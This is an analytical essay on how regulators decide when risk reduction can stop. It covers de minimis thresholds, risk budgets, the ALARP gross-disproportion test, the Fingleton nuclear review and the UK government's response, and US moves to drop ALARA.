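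Its supporters disagree widely about what counts as very small. According to the essay *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. It matters whether the threshold applies to a day or a year, since a man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk every day for a year has ignored a total risk of about 3.6 per cent. Risks below Monton's threshold stay tiny even when added up over ordinary numbers of repetitions. But his threshold is 2 billion times lower than HSE's broadly acceptable level, so although it would protect an agent from being swayed by extravagant promises, it would not help a safety engineer decide when to stop reducing risk.

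### The objection from division

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no single threshold suits every population. Ignoring a risk of 1 in 10,000 might seem reasonable for 100 people. But in a population of 10²⁰, even a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion would mean 100 million expected deaths, though the philosopher Martin Peterson thought nobody doubted that such a risk was negligible. The threshold must therefore depend on context, and someone has to decide how large the context is.

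Their argument also works with ordinary numbers. Suppose 100 towns of 100,000 people each consider a chemical that gives every resident a one in a million chance of death. Each town expects a tenth of a death and might reasonably call the risk negligible. If all the towns accept the chemical for that reason, they should expect ten deaths in total, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. Applying the principle to everyone at once would avoid this, but a regulator would have to predict how long people will use the chemical and which other chemicals will follow it. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle is wrong if people apply it locally and unusable if they apply it globally.

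A current dispute about British wildlife law also concerns whether a limit should apply to each project or to the total. Courts have left developers little room to treat an impact on a protected site as de minimis, and in one case the loss of 0.54 per cent of a habitat counted as harm to the site. Fingleton recommends that de minimis effects should not count, even where they contribute to the combined effect of several projects. Twenty projects that each removed 0.54 per cent would together remove almost 11 per cent, and if each loss were de minimis, no developer would be responsible for the total. The UK government has promised guidance with slightly different wording, which exempts a de minimis effect that "results from in-combination effects with other projects". Read literally, this exempts projects only if their combined effect is de minimis, which is the safer rule.

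Lundgren and Stefánsson make a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the threshold, the principle treats the paints as equally good. Yet the harmless paint is never worse and might be better, so anyone choosing for the children should prefer it. A defender could use small risks to break ties, but if the harmful paint were a penny cheaper, the paints would no longer be tied and the principle would favor the harmful one.

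### Attempts to repair the principle

Defenders of the de minimis principle have tried several ways round the division problem. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that Aven and Seif call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". The exchange is about whether it helps to require good knowledge of a risk before ignoring it. That requirement is sensible, but the 100 towns could know the chemical's risk exactly and still make the same mistake.

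Discounting improbable outcomes is also difficult when every outcome is improbable. In a raffle with a million tickets, each ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, but one of them will certainly win. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that a discounter needs a procedure for separating such cases from those where discounting is appropriate, and that some procedures bring back the extreme conclusions discounting was meant to prevent. Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed that the threshold should never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. That works for the raffle but not for many safety problems. If there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing happens, and 500,000 different fatal accidents with a one in a million chance each, his condition still permits a threshold of 1 in 100,000. An agent using that threshold would ignore every one of the accidents, although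 together they make up a 50 per cent chance of a death.

Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) replaces the probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an event would be. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this version too in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). For safety, the main drawback of an abnormality threshold is that major accidents usually are abnormal, so engineers would have grounds to ignore the rare combinations of failures they most need to study.

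A more promising approach adds the small probabilities together before comparing them with the threshold. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen contrasts simpler "naive" discounting with "tail discounting", in which an agent ignores only the best and worst extremes of what might happen. The agent can rank the outcomes from worst to best and cut off the worst ones until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Dividing one disaster into twenty equally bad versions then makes no difference. The summary also reports Kosonen's view that the chance that a group's combined efforts will succeed matters, as well as the chance that one person's will.

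Tail discounting still doesn't settle how many decisions to combine, and it discards the worst outcomes first. With a threshold of 1 in a million, an agent would ignore a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone in a country, but would still count far more likely minor injuries. F–N criteria, by contrast, set lower frequency limits for larger accidents.

Razdan's short preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes that AI agents ignore risks below a cut-off, which should be at least as high as the probability that the agent's own reasoning is faulty. If the cut-off were 1 in 10 billion for each action, an agent that took a billion actions a year could still ignore risks that together would be expected to cause about one harm every ten years. Razdan accepts that severe but very unlikely dangers may need a separate analysis with a different threshold, which is a large exception for a safety rule.

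Rejecting the principle has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of risky choice has an unattractive implication. Under a reckless theory, one should give up a sure benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Under a timid theory, one may refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by abandoning the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

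Safety regulators can usually leave that paradox unresolved, because it depends on enormous stakes and extremely small probabilities. Most of the time they are deciding whether to accept a risk they have already estimated, and they can do that by setting a limit on the total risk. Drivers do something similar. A seat belt makes little difference to the chance of surviving one short trip, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100 and suggests that people wear seat belts as a general policy against that larger risk.

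### Sharing one total among many activities

A risk budget sets an acceptable total risk and gives each activity a share. The chance that at least one of several accidents happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if one accident makes another more likely. So if every activity stays within its share, and the shares add up to no more than the acceptable total, the combined risk is acceptable. The estimates must include accidents that arise only when activities interact, because those do not belong to any one activity.

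Radiation protection already works partly this way. The highest recommended planning dose from any one source is less than a third of the legal limit for the public, so a person could live near three such sources and remain below the limit. This answers part of Lundgren and Stefánsson's objection, because the manager of one source only has to stay within a share and doesn't need to predict what all the others will do. Whoever sets the shares still has to estimate how many sources there will be, and should reserve part of the limit for new ones.

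Giving each source an equal share of the total risk limit is easy to explain but often wasteful. If a company can remove a given amount of risk from its cranes for £10,000 but would have to spend £10 million to remove the same amount from its reactor, it should start with the cranes and allow the reactor a larger share. Limits on the risk to each person must still apply, or the cheapest plan might concentrate the danger on a few people.

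A risk budget has to cover all copies of an AI together. A developer that wanted no more than one expected harm a year from a billion AI actions could allow an average risk of 1 in a billion per action, with a few riskier actions exceeding that average. But if the developer ran 1,000 copies and gave each its own budget of one expected harm a year, the budgets would allow 1,000 expected harms a year in total.

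Britain's nuclear defence and decommissioning programmes lack an owner of this kind. Fingleton points out that each dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk, must make risks ALARP only for the hazards it controls. A delay to safety improvements at a dockyard could affect the safety of submarines at sea, but nobody has a duty to make the combined risk ALARP. He wants a "controlling mind" to manage this "portfolio risk". The Ministry of Defence would do so for warheads and submarines, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for decommissioning. In Recommendation 9, he asks both bodies to adopt "top-down risk apportionment" by December 2027, taking account of how activities depend on one another. The UK government has promised to change policy and law by the end of 2027 to provide for an ultimate decision-maker on risk and for sharing risk from the top down.

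For example, suppose that closing a dock for repairs would lower the dockworkers' total risk by 1 expected death in 100,000 years, but would keep submarines at sea for longer and add 3 expected deaths in 100,000 years among their crews. Managers who considered only the dockyard's hazards would close the dock, but a controlling mind would weigh both risks and postpone the repairs or find another berth.

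One difficulty with the plan is that Recommendation 9 and the government's response describe how to divide risk but give no figure for the total. Fingleton's aim is "an overall ALARP position", which depends on a cost test rather than a fixed cap. Another difficulty is that he wants each dutyholder to keep its existing legal responsibilities. If the repairs were reasonably practicable for the dockyard, it could break the law by following an instruction to postpone them, even though the instruction would save lives overall. The promised legislation would need to specify which duty prevails.

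## Testing whether further reduction is worth its cost

Limits and risk budgets cap total risk, but they do not show whether a dutyholder should spend more on safety. That depends on whether the next measure is "reasonably practicable", a phrase British judges interpreted in a case about a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable for the Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, to secure the road's roof and sides. HSE still treats the case as the key authority on what is "reasonably practicable".

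Lord Justice Asquith described a computation in which the mine owner puts the amount of risk on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it on the other. Owners escape liability if they show "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. "Reasonably practicable" is therefore narrower than "physically possible", and owners need not do everything they could. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

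The owner has to prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, and loses if the evidence on cost is inconclusive. The miner's family did not have to show that props were worth their price. This is sensible because the owner knows what props cost and where the rock is weak, while the family probably knows neither. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, contrasts ALARP with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to pay for measures that cost more than they are worth.

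The European Commission later challenged the British rule in case C-127/05. It argued that a European directive made employers responsible for every aspect of their workers' safety, and that Britain could not limit this duty to what was reasonably practicable. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not proved that the British wording broke the directive. Britain kept the phrase, but the court did not endorse any particular way of weighing cost against risk.

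### Starting with good practice

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors that it reissued in October 2025, reduces the test to two questions. What more could the company do to lower the risk, and why shouldn't it?

Most companies never calculate whether reducing a risk further is worth the cost. They start with relevant good practice, the established measures that a regulator accepts as normally satisfying the law. HSE thinks that probably most of its judgements are comparisons between what a company does and those measures. Whoever established the practice has already weighed its cost against the risk, so a company that follows it doesn't need to do so again, although its legal duty remains. The most authoritative sources of good practice are Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special legal status, followed by regulators' own guidance, standards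 from other bodies, and unwritten industry practice.

"Good practice" means practice that is good enough to meet the law, and ONR tells inspectors not to demand best practice. A stricter standard does not become compulsory because a few employers adopt it, and a practice common to a whole industry may still be inadequate. A company can depart from good practice if its alternative protects people at least as well, because good practice is a regulator's policy and not a statutory requirement.

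The practice must also suit the case it is applied to. Fingleton describes a boiling water reactor whose designers put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lifting limit from Sizewell B, a reactor with a fundamentally different design. One of the proposed alternatives needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the dispute had taken significant time and money.

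### Listing further measures

Good practice may not exist for a new technology, or may cover only some of its dangers. The company then has to list what else it could do. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. It expects the company to start from the safest option and to consider partial versions and combinations.

Partial versions of a safety measure matter because a company could otherwise reject a good idea by costing it on too large a scale. If barriers at all 100 of a railway's level crossings would cost far too much, the railway may still have to install them at the five most dangerous. HSE expects companies to check individual locations even after ruling out a measure for the whole system.

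The list ends when neither the company nor the inspectors can identify another measure that looks reasonable at first sight. At that point HSE considers the risk ALARP, so a less imaginative team will finish sooner. HSE treats the search for measures as a team effort and requires inspectors to discuss the options face to face with the company whenever the societal risk is appreciable.

### Estimating the benefit and the sacrifice

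For each measure, the company estimates how much risk it would remove. The estimate covers workers, neighbours and anyone else an accident could harm, but only for reasonably foreseeable dangers that the company can control or whose effects it can limit. HSE warns that an estimated accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. When the uncertainty is that large, or the worst case would harm many people, HSE expects companies to take measures that seem reasonable, even if a calculation cannot establish their value.

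The company then estimates the sacrifice. HSE accepts only costs that are necessary to carry out the measure, so a company cannot reject a simple guard because an elaborate one would be too expensive. The company can count lost profit, but only the loss that the measure causes. Suppose a power station loses £1 million for each day it is shut, and a new valve takes five days to fit. If engineers can fit the valve during a planned shutdown that lasts one day longer as a result, the lost profit is £1 million, not £5 million. The company must also subtract any money the measure saves, such as the cost of replacing equipment that an accident would have destroyed.

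Regulators ignore whether a particular company can afford the measure. A struggling firm has the same duty as a rich competitor, and its workers have the same protection. ONR accepts that a company's difficulty in doing several things at once can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". In that case the company gets longer to act, but a lack of money does not excuse it from acting.

### The formula

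If these estimates are in money, the test becomes a comparison of two numbers. A company must take a measure if:

cost ≤ disproportion factor × (reduction in yearly frequency × years × value of the harm prevented)

The part in brackets is the expected benefit over the life of the measure. The company may refuse the measure only if its cost exceeds that benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, the formula is an ordinary cost-benefit test.

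The value of the harm usually depends mostly on the value of preventing a fatality, which is the total people would pay for many small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is £2 million. This figure is not compensation for a death or a limit on what anyone should spend to rescue a particular person.

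HSE gives inspectors a figure of about £1 million for the value of a human life, taken from its 2001 framework. The government now uses a higher figure. Fingleton criticises a £100 million tunnel built to protect 300 bats from the HS2 railway, and calculates that more than £300,000 was spent per bat. Fingleton puts this at a sixth of the value of a human life in the *Green Book*, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, which implies a Treasury figure of between £1.8 million and £2 million. The examples below use £2 million.

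### A £1 million measure against an explosion

HSE gives its new staff two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

The second judgement is clearly right if the explosion would otherwise happen, but a company usually faces only a chance of an explosion, and HSE gives no frequency. At £2 million per death, 150 deaths are valued at £300 million. The table assumes that the measure removes the danger entirely and lasts 25 years, and it leaves out injuries and damage.

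| Yearly chance of the explosion | Expected benefit over 25 years | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £7,500,000 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £750,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £75,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £7,500 | 133 |

When the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the measure's benefit is several times its cost. At 1 in 10,000, the cost exceeds the benefit, but the company must still buy the measure because HSE requires measures that cost up to perhaps twice their benefit, even when the risk is already small. At 1 in a million, the company could refuse.

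The case of 1 in 100,000 is harder. A ratio of 13 would normally be enough to refuse a measure at this level of risk. But if injuries, damage and cleanup costs together were worth as much as the deaths, including them would bring the ratio below 7, and an inspector might reasonably insist on the measure. The decision then depends on which harms the company counted, so an inspector should check that before arguing about the factor.

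HSE's inspectors often do the same calculation differently. They divide the cost of the measure by the number of deaths it should prevent, then divide the result by the value of preventing a fatality. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the measure prevents 0.375 expected deaths over 25 years, at a cost of about £2.7 million per death prevented. Dividing that by £2 million gives 1.3 again.

### How far a larger factor extends the work

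In the earlier illustration, where each £1 million measure cuts the remaining probability tenfold, the second measure saves £450,000 and the third saves £45,000. With a factor of 3, the company must pay up to £1.35 million for the second and £135,000 for the third. With a factor of 10, those limits rise to £4.5 million and £450,000. Under either factor, the company has to take the second measure but does not have to take the third.

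Each measure brings a tenth of the benefit of the one before, so multiplying the factor by ten adds only one more measure. With any finite factor, the company eventually reaches a measure it may refuse. An instruction to minimise harm acts like an infinite factor, so it never allows the company to stop.

The illustration covers a single year. If each measure lasted for 25 years at no extra cost, the third would save £1.125 million and the company would have to buy it even at a factor of 1. At a factor of 10, it would also have to buy the fourth. The assumed lifetime can therefore matter more than the factor, and the owner of an old plant has a reason to claim it will close soon. ONR may accept that argument if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead. It does not generally accept that an increase in risk is justified just because it will be brief.

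### Comparing the next step or the whole package

HSE's advice on choosing between options can produce an odd result. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation. It expects the company to choose the option that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, and says it cannot accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is significantly cheaper.

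Suppose removing a risk entirely is worth £2 million. One system costs £1 million and removes 90 per cent of the risk, and another costs £5 million and removes 91 per cent. Compared with doing nothing, the more expensive system costs £5 million for a benefit of £1.82 million, a ratio of about 2.7, so a company using a disproportion factor of 3 would have to choose it. But compared with the cheaper system, it costs an extra £4 million for only £20,000 of additional benefit, a ratio of 200.

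A company should therefore apply the test to the next step as well as to the whole package. HSE treats additional safety barriers this way when it warns staff against a "belt and braces" approach. A barrier is compulsory only if the cost of introducing it is not grossly disproportionate.

### Where the factors come from

Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed a disproportion factor. ONR traces its figures to suggestions made by John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, at the Sizewell B inquiry. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about 2 when the risk was low and around 10 when it was higher.

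HSE gives inspectors of hazardous installations a similar scale. The factor is at least 1 (possibly at least 2) close to the broadly acceptable level and at least 10 at the limit of tolerability. Inspectors use their judgement between those levels. Fingleton reports that the nuclear industry has in practice used 1 at the Basic Safety Objective and 10 at the Basic Safety Level.

These numbers have less authority than their wide use suggests. They began as one official's suggestions at a planning inquiry, and HSE's figures are minimums, so a company cannot assume that it may refuse a measure because the costs are 11 times the benefits. HSE insists that the disproportion must always be gross, but a factor of 1, the bottom of the scale, would let a company refuse a measure that cost slightly more than its benefit. HSE partly addresses this by noting that a factor of 2 may not differ significantly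 from 1 when the estimates are so uncertain.

### Why the factor rises with the risk

HSE bases the rising scale on Lord Justice Tucker's remark that cost should weigh less as the risk grows, though it admits that no authoritative case has considered the question. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation already fits that remark, because a given cost weighs less against the larger benefit of removing a larger risk. A factor that rises with the risk gives safety extra weight on top of this, which needs a separate justification.

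Fairness is one reason to spend more on reducing risk for people who face more of it. Suppose 1,000 neighbours of one plant each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and 100,000 neighbours of another each face a risk of 1 in a million. Halving the risk at either plant would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth £100,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would allow the same spending at both. With Locke's factors, the first company would have to spend up to about £1 million a year and the second about £200,000. Each neighbour of the first plant bears 100 times as much risk for other people's benefit as each neighbour of the second, which is a good reason to do more for them.

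The rising factor also makes the limit of tolerability less abrupt. Without it, a company whose risk was just below the limit could refuse a measure that cost slightly more than its benefit, while a company just above the limit might have to close.

But this fairness means that the same spending can prevent fewer deaths. At a factor of 10, a company may spend £20 million to prevent one expected death. The same money would prevent five deaths at £4 million each, the most that a factor of 2 requires. Anyone dividing a fixed safety budget would have to decide how many extra deaths to accept to protect the people at greatest risk. ALARP avoids that question by giving each company its own duty instead of a share of a common fund.

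HSE's other reason for using a larger factor at higher risk is that estimates can be wrong. Underestimating a high risk leads to more unexpected deaths and injuries than underestimating a low one, so the larger factor gives protection where mistakes do most damage. This works only if the estimates are not already biased towards safety. HSE asks for "cautious best estimates". If an analyst triples both the frequency and the harm to be cautious, then applies a factor of 10, the company could have to spend 90 times the benefit it actually expects.

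### The dispute over "gross"

The 1974 Act requires what is "reasonably practicable" and does not contain the word "gross". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about factory workers' hearing, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On his reading, employers only had to show that they had done all that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton reports that people disagree about whether the comment is binding, and regards the case law as inconsistent. ONR's current guide still uses the test from *Edwards*.

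Recommendation 8 of Fingleton's review would settle the matter by replacing gross disproportion with proportionality throughout the duties in the 1974 Act. New regulations would list what to consider:

- the nature of the hazard
- its likelihood
- the degree of harm and the number of people it could affect
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or regulators
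- whether the measure might prevent or restrict a desirable activity

The wording came largely from the law firm Burges Salmon. Nail (2025), writing for the firm in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, says the recommended test is the same in substance as the one the firm submitted. He welcomes the change and notes that it would affect health and safety law well beyond the nuclear industry, because the Act covers employers in general.

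Fingleton's best argument is that companies need to know what the law requires. He wants them to use cost-benefit analysis much more, since most nuclear companies now defend their decisions with qualitative arguments that give them little basis for challenging an inspector's demands. But that analysis is of limited use if nobody knows whether the cost must be slightly more than the benefit or ten times as much. He also notes that countries other than Britain do not use gross disproportion, and that the ICRP refers only to proportionate decisions.

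The replacement Fingleton proposes would not provide that certainty. It lists six considerations without weighting them, so a company considering a safety measure that costs three times its benefit still could not tell whether to buy it. Fingleton wants regulators to "err on the side of proportionality", but proportionality is the balance between safety and cost, so a regulator can only err towards more safety or towards less cost.

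Removing "gross" would also have its largest effect in the wrong place, near the limit of tolerability, where the factor is 10 and people have the most to lose. In the £1 million-step illustration, a company whose risk was just below the limit could refuse the second measure, which both factors now require. Much of Fingleton's criticism concerns expensive work on tiny risks, but the change would hardly alter the calculation for those, because by his own account the factor is already 1.

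The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* makes the more radical proposal of scrapping ALARP. It argues that regulators take the blame for an accident but bear none of the cost of extra safety, so they keep asking for more. This is plausible, but inspectors would have the same incentive under a plain cost-benefit test. Someone would still have to be willing to refuse demands that failed the test, and that depends more on who reviews inspectors' decisions than on the disproportion factor.

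### The government's response

In its March 2026 response, the UK government kept the gross disproportion test but promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, so that nuclear employers could tell what it meant in practice. It planned to consult industry and trade unions by summer 2026 and to finish any changes before the end of the year. It also promised that the new definition would not reduce the protection of workers or the public.

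That promise limits what the definition can do. If inspectors now use a factor of 10 for the largest risks, a statutory factor of 3 would reduce protection, while a statutory factor of 10 would make current practice clearer but no cheaper. Ministers could still save money by explaining how to estimate costs and benefits, or by confirming that the test applies to the next step in reducing risk.

The planned regulations will need careful drafting. The response describes the case law as requiring a measure "provided that the benefit in risk reduction is not 'grossly disproportionate' to the cost". This reverses the test and, read literally, would excuse a company from a measure whose benefit was enormous compared with its cost. An annex to the response describes the regulations as defining "proportionality", which is closer to Fingleton's wording, so it is unclear which term the law will define.

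The wider programme is running late. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September. Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days overdue. Meanwhile, ONR has changed its own policy. Its new *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement* emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. This may help a company defend an alternative design, but it does not change the cost test.

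### The case for keeping a bias towards safety

39 Essex Chambers urges closer scrutiny of the move to "proportionate" regulation because British nuclear regulation has traditionally applied proportionality within a highly precautionary framework. Tradition is a weak reason to keep a rule that wastes money, but there are better reasons to keep it.

The company that pays for a measure usually also produces the estimates, so it can choose a high estimate of the cost and a low one of the accident frequency. An inspector may not have the information to challenge either. At a factor of 1, the company can avoid the measure by slightly adjusting a borderline estimate, but at a factor of 10 it would have to distort the figures much more, which would be easier to notice.

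The company also keeps the money it saves by refusing a measure, while its workers and neighbours bear the remaining risk. Weighing cost and safety equally means counting a pound saved by the company the same as a pound's worth of safety lost by a neighbour. A bias towards safety partly corrects this, and it makes sense for the bias to be greatest where a few people bear a large risk.

Omitted harms are a weaker justification for a multiplier. ONR already expects companies to count clean-up costs and wider social and economic damage when an accident would affect people off site. Adding a known harm to the estimated benefit of reducing the risk is more accurate than covering it with a general multiplier, and doing both counts the harm twice. A multiplier doesn't help with harms too large to price, because there is no reliable figure to multiply.

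The bias would be easier to defend if regulators published the factor for each level of risk and asked for best estimates rather than cautious ones. Companies could then predict the result, and the public could see how much extra they were paying for safety. ONR is reluctant to go that far. It regards ALARP as mainly a qualitative judgement, and does not allow cost-benefit analysis to settle a case alone or to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. Those restrictions are sensible when an estimated frequency may be ten times too high or too low, but an inspector who relies on qualitative reasons should still have to say roughly what cost would be too high.

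## Judging whether the work stopped too late or too early

A company that stops safety work too early leaves people exposed to a risk it should have reduced, which may lead to an accident and a public inquiry. If it stops too late, it spends money and time on reductions too small to justify them. The result is a higher electricity bill or a power station that opens years late, and few people will trace either to a particular safety requirement.

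Judging whether a company stopped reducing a risk too late or too early requires looking at why it stopped where it did, because results alone are poor evidence. A company can make a risk ALARP and still have an accident, since a 1 in 10,000 event sometimes happens, and another company can neglect a serious danger for decades without having one.

### Signs that the work went on too long

One sign that the work stopped too late is that a standard was tightened even though nobody had found the danger to be greater. In 2006 Britain's nuclear regulator lowered several of its dose objectives, the levels below which inspectors normally stop asking for further reductions. Fingleton reports that the regulator did this because average doses in the industry had fallen, and that ONR acknowledges its risk estimates had not changed significantly.

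Falling doses show that companies have found practicable ways to reduce them, and ALARP requires other companies to consider those methods. But the objective is supposed to mark the point at which a risk is too small to justify an inspector's time, and good industry performance doesn't change that point. If the objective were tightened whenever doses fell, each success would make the next company's task harder.

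Good practice can tighten in the same way. Fingleton describes how the latest plant's design and safety case (the documents that set out why a plant is safe) can become the standard for the next one. Suppose each of five successive reactors adds a £20 million feature that brings £1 million of safety benefit, and each designer copies everything in the reactor before. The fifth reactor then has £100 million of features for £5 million of benefit, although no single designer chose to spend that much. ONR's policy is that a practice does not become compulsory just because a few companies adopt it, so this happens when inspectors and companies don't follow that policy.

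A safety requirement that increases risk is another sign that the work stopped too late. In the dispute over the boiling water reactor's fuel pool, inspectors cited a lifting limit from a different type of reactor, and according to Fingleton, some of the alternatives they proposed would have increased the risk. A reviewer who finds that a requirement makes a plant more dangerous can reject it without calculating its cost.

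The designers of the same reactor also added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton says this expensive change cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the reduction is 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers a person's annual risk of death by 1 in 200 million under the linear no-threshold model. Even if 100,000 people each avoided that dose every year for 60 years, the filters would prevent only 0.03 expected deaths, worth £60,000 at £2 million per death. This estimate is very rough, because the ICRP warns against adding up such tiny doses. Fingleton gives no price for the filters, but new ventilation for two nuclear facilities would almost certainly cost many times more than £60,000.

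Strict standards can also spread from the hazards that need them to ordinary hazards nearby. Fingleton found that companies often apply nuclear standards to lifting equipment, high-voltage electricity and chemicals simply because these are on a nuclear site, even when a failure could not affect nuclear safety. A crane that is safe enough for a car factory is no more dangerous on a nuclear site, unless it could drop something on the nuclear plant.

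### Why companies give in

According to Fingleton, companies do the extra work because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more. This can be sensible for the company but bad for everyone else. In an invented example, an inspector questions a design, and adding a £2 million barrier would settle the matter. Contesting it would mean spending £500,000 on specialists and delaying the project for six months at £1 million a month, with an even chance of losing and having to buy the barrier anyway. The expected cost of arguing is £7.5 million, so the company buys the barrier, even if the safety benefit is worth only £10,000. After 50 such decisions, it has spent £100 million.

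A company is more likely to argue when a single demand is very expensive. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility. The regulator agreed, and Fingleton puts the saving at about £94 million in capital costs and nine months. This suggests that some of the excess elsewhere comes from companies that never asked for a proportionate approach. Modular manufacturing could have saved one company substantial time and money. The company told Fingleton it had rejected the idea partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator told him that nobody had asked.

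Inspectors have little reason to discourage unnecessary work, since they don't pay for it but may share the blame for an accident. Fingleton says regulators will often tell a company that its proposal is not good enough without saying what would be, because they think the company should work that out. Much of the industry also faces little competition, so companies have weak incentives to control costs. Many companies and some regulators hire consultants who benefit from complicated safety cases.

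An inspector who rejects a proposal should have to describe an acceptable one, and companies should be able to appeal quickly. In the example, a decision within two weeks would cut the cost of the delay from £6 million to about £500,000. The expected cost of arguing would then be about £2 million, roughly the price of the barrier. Making regulators pay for the measures they demand would be a bad solution, because they would then save money by approving dangerous plants.

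### How much the Review proves

The Prime Minister commissioned the Review to make nuclear projects faster and better value without compromising safety, and the Review took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It therefore looked mainly for unnecessary work. Its cases show that British companies sometimes stop too late, but they can't show how often, or whether companies stop too late more often than too early.

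Fingleton does not cite the evidence for individual case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Readers therefore cannot compare a company's account of a dispute with the inspector's. The 2006 change is the best-supported example because ONR published its own explanation. The filters and the fuel pool are plausible examples, but a reader would want to see the inspectors' safety argument from the time.

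The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers want the move to proportionality scrutinised closely, and some of the environmental groups that gave evidence to the Review are also critical of it. Some of these critics thought the current system worked well, and blamed high costs mainly on developers who had not planned enough to limit damage to nature. A witness defending the Review before a UK parliamentary committee answered a different complaint, that it simply blamed risk-averse regulators, by saying it had identified a problem with the whole system. The Review supports this account, since Fingleton also criticises ministers and companies, and accepts that regulation is not the only cause of late and expensive projects.

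### The American answer

The United States is trying to end the open-ended duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider fixed limits. In January 2026 the Energy Department, which regulates radiation at its own laboratories and weapons sites, ordered ALARA removed from its rules. The NRC then published a proposed rule that would keep its dose limits but remove the duty to reduce doses further below them. Companies would instead follow requirements graded by how high the doses are.

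Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the proposal in an interview with the broadcaster Terry Gerton. He compared ALARA to a rule that drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers, police officers and courts would disagree about what that meant, and he thought the road would be no safer. He said the proposal would probably change little at the country's 94 operating reactors, because their radiation programmes already include ALARA. It would matter more to the designer of a very small reactor, who has to know how much shielding it needs.

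Nieh is right that a designer needs an end point, but a dose limit is a bad one. The American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year. Under the linear no-threshold model, that dose carries a 1 in 400 risk of death, and receiving it every year for 40 years carries a risk of about 1 in 10. Few workers receive nearly that much, partly because of ALARA programmes. How well the graded approach protects workers will depend on how demanding its requirements are and the doses at which they begin.

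The NRC could also give ALARA an end point by putting a price on dose, as it has done before. Since the 1970s, Appendix I to its reactor licensing rules has required designers to add equipment for cleaning up discharges, starting with the best value for money, until the next item would cost more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a hundredth of a sievert received by one person, so at a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, the limit comes to $2 million for each death prevented. The figure is old and a regulator might well choose a higher one, but it lets a designer calculate when to stop.

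Gerton put to Nieh the critics' argument that the science has not fundamentally changed. Nieh answered that the effects of very low doses remain unsettled and that the rule is not meant to settle them. This answer weakens his case for removing the duty, because if a low dose may still cause cancer, a measure that reduces the dose at almost no cost is still worth taking.

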